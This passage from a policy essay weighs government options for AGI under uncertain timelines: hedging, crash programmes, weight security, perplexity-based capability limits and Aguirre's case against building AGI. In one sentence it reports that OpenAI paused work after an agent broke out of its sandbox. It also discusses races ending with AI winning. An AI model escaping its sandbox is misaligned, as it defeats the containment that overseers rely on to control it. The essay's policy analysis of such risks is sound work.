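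The events of 2026 have made their position more conditional. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study the possibility of such a discontinuity. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

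METR and Epoch AI found a similar gap. The Riemann proof, released ten days after the announcement, is consistent with that gap because Lean could check every step. The Zero Energy result is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before AI changes patient care, but an attacker needs no such approval. Slow diffusion therefore gives a state more time to respond to a rival's factories than to its hackers. This difference weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but strengthens their case for resilience.

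Other critics reject much more of the framework. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI without aligning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, but a government may not need one if some policies make sense under both.

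### Five policies in three worlds

Suppose "soon" means within the ten years that a ministry plans for, and "late" means any time after that.

| Policy | AGI soon | AGI late | AGI never | Waste if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | May win a lead, but may also cause a war or an accident | Buys chips that will be obsolete and alarms rivals early | Leaves data centres that can run ordinary AI | Much of the money, and any trust between rivals |
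| Securing model weights | Makes the most dangerous models harder to steal | Protects each generation in the meantime | Protects trade secrets and models that are good at hacking | Some delay to research |
| Monitoring rivals' progress | Gives warning | Shows that there is time to negotiate | Helps prevent a race against nobody | Analysts' time |
| Stronger cyber and biological defences | Limit the damage, though some will not be ready | Have time to mature | Still help against hackers and epidemics | Very little |
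| Talks on limits | May slow development, or may come too late | Leave time to set up inspections | Can still produce rules for existing AI | Diplomats' time, or useful AI if the limits are too strict |

Every policy except the crash programme has some value in every scenario. The case for cyber defence is strongest, because the Zero Energy result shows that the danger already exists. The crash programme is useful in only one scenario. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, which called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, assumed that there was an AGI competition with China to win.

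Securing a model's weights can delay development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If a company has a six-month lead that theft would wipe out, a six-week delay uses up about 23% of it. The delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk of theft by more than 23 percentage points. A smaller cut would be enough if the better security also protected later models.

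As a basis for monitoring, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic can publish these figures about itself and let outside evaluators check them. American officials would need the same figures from Chinese companies, which is a reason to start talks with China even if limits are a long way off.

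The invented figures below illustrate how a government might choose a policy without settling on a date. Each figure is a loss, so lower is better. The losses include the cost of each policy, which is 5 for hedging (the four cheaper policies together) and 30 for a crash programme.

| Choice | AGI soon | AGI late | AGI never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
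| Hedge | 55 | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Regret is the difference between a choice's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same world. If AGI comes late, for instance, the crash programme loses 60 and hedging loses 20, so the regret from choosing the crash programme is 40. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed making the choice whose largest regret is smallest. Here that choice is hedging, and identifying it requires no probabilities.

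A government that does use probabilities should prefer the crash programme only if it puts the chance of AGI within ten years above roughly 67% to 73%, depending on how it divides the remaining probability between "late" and "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance somewhat below 20%, though on a demanding definition of AGI. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates could well put it above the threshold.

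The choice depends more on the figures in the first column than on the date. If a crash programme makes AGI more dangerous, raising the programme's loss in that column from 40 to 70, hedging is best in all three worlds. But if the advantage claim is true and hedging would leave the country defenceless against a rival, the loss from hedging might be well over 80, and Savage's rule would then favour the crash programme. So a government that hedges can postpone judgement on the timing claim, but it still has to judge the advantage claim now.

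### Proposals to limit AI by choice

A government that hedges usually prepares for AGI's arrival as an event outside its control, while other proposals treat it as a decision. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. On 30 November 2026 two of them, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future.

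OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also insists on continuing to build smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the post's two principles. First, developers should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which they could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

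Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concludes that this amounts to having no limits. He is right that a limit without a number or an inspector binds nobody. Still, Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of its sandbox, so its leaders at least accept that a company can pause even at some disadvantage to itself.

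If every developer obeyed a limit, it would act like the ceiling in the growth model described earlier, and followers would catch up with the leader. That would suit a government that fears a rival's dominance, but one that hopes to dominate would have to give up that hope.

The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

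perplexity = *e*^loss.

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each company commit not to go below a given level until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it applies to the result. A limit on computing power would need regular tightening, as Barnett noted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who makes a similar point and calls the measure "directionally much better than just compute".

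Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied four days after Altman and Brockman's post. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He finds loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It misses much of what makes models capable. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems.
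- Companies could easily game it. For example, perplexity depends on the text that the model has to predict, so a company that chose its own test text could make a model look weaker than it is.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because they could make a model more capable without lowering its loss.

These drawbacks are serious because the recent successes are largely on tasks suited to reinforcement learning. A limit would probably need to combine loss with tests of the finished model. It would also be harder to check across borders. American analysts could measure the perplexity of a Chinese model if its developer published the version from before reinforcement learning, but not if the developer kept the model secret.

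Another option is to limit the speed of AI improvement. According to Landymore, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In Ord's model, any minimum time between rounds of improvement rules out a singularity, but 14 days would still allow 26 rounds a year. If each round doubled AI's ability, that would be a 67 million-fold increase. The wait gives people a chance to examine a new model, but it would hardly limit the speed of improvement.

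### Aguirre's case for not building AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to keep AI as a tool and to "close the gates" to systems that are autonomous, general and smarter than humans. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that a race can end in only four ways:

1. An agreement or an outside force stops it.
2. One side builds powerful AGI and stops everyone else.
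3. The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
4. Several racers reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre thinks an agreement would take unprecedented coordination once a race is under way, because each side will say that the other would rush ahead. A side that is about to win has to disempower its rivals, who will see this coming and try to seize or destroy its project. If the racers destroy each other's projects, that probably means a catastrophic war. If several racers reach superintelligence, either they lose control of it or hostile states each command enormous power, which he expects to lead to war as well. He concludes that unless people stop the race, it will end in catastrophic conflict or with AI winning.

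Aguirre's argument applies even if researchers learn to make AGI perfectly obedient, unlike arguments that rest only on the danger of losing control. An obedient AGI would still threaten all of its owner's adversaries, and he sees no institution that could develop one without inviting attack.

But the list omits a race that ends in disappointment or merges into ordinary commercial competition. This could happen if AGI proves too difficult or too expensive, or if it spreads gradually without giving anyone the power to stop the others. Aguirre's conclusion therefore depends on the advantage claim, or at least on governments believing it. If Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence is right, the list's second ending would also alarm a rival less, making war less likely.

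Aguirre assumes AGI is possible but rejects strong inevitability, since he thinks governments can still ban its development. Past cases of restraint give him some support, but none involved rival great powers that both badly wanted the technology. If AGI turns out to be impossible, a ban would do little harm as long as the rules covered only what he wants to exclude. Badly drawn rules could also block useful systems. A ban would do the most harm if AGI was possible and would have been safe.

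### Whether hedging is too slow

If AGI is only a year or two away, hedging may achieve very little. Treaties and new defences take years, and the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI may barely have started work by then. By the time monitoring gives a clear warning, the leader may already be too far ahead to catch. Someone who expects this will think that a balanced set of precautions means gradually losing the race.

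CNAS (2025) argues that uncertainty calls for a nimble approach that makes policymakers aware of the risks and able to respond quickly. A response works only if it takes less time than the warning allows. Officials who get six months' warning will fail if they need 18 months to pass a law, hire inspectors and agree on procedures, but they can succeed if they have done enough of that work beforehand to need only four. Mitre's contingency plans help officials respond faster, while better monitoring gives them earlier warning.

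The US government can act fast when it already has the legal power, as it did against Anthropic's models in June. Halting a training run would be harder, but officials could prepare the legal powers to do that too.

A crash programme also takes years. The original Manhattan Project took about three, and new power stations and chip factories can take as long. If AGI is a year away, companies will build it mostly with the chips and staff they have now, and an emergency programme could do little more than secure their laboratories and redirect their work. A government that has already hedged would be better able to do both.

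The objection is strongest if AGI is perhaps three to five years away, which would leave enough time for a crash programme to matter but might not leave enough for a treaty. A government could prepare for that case by doing the slow parts of a larger effort early, such as approving sites for power stations, which would be useful anyway. It could postpone the expensive and provocative parts until the evidence was better. Rivals might still mistake these preparations for the start of a race, so the government would have to explain them and accept some inspection.
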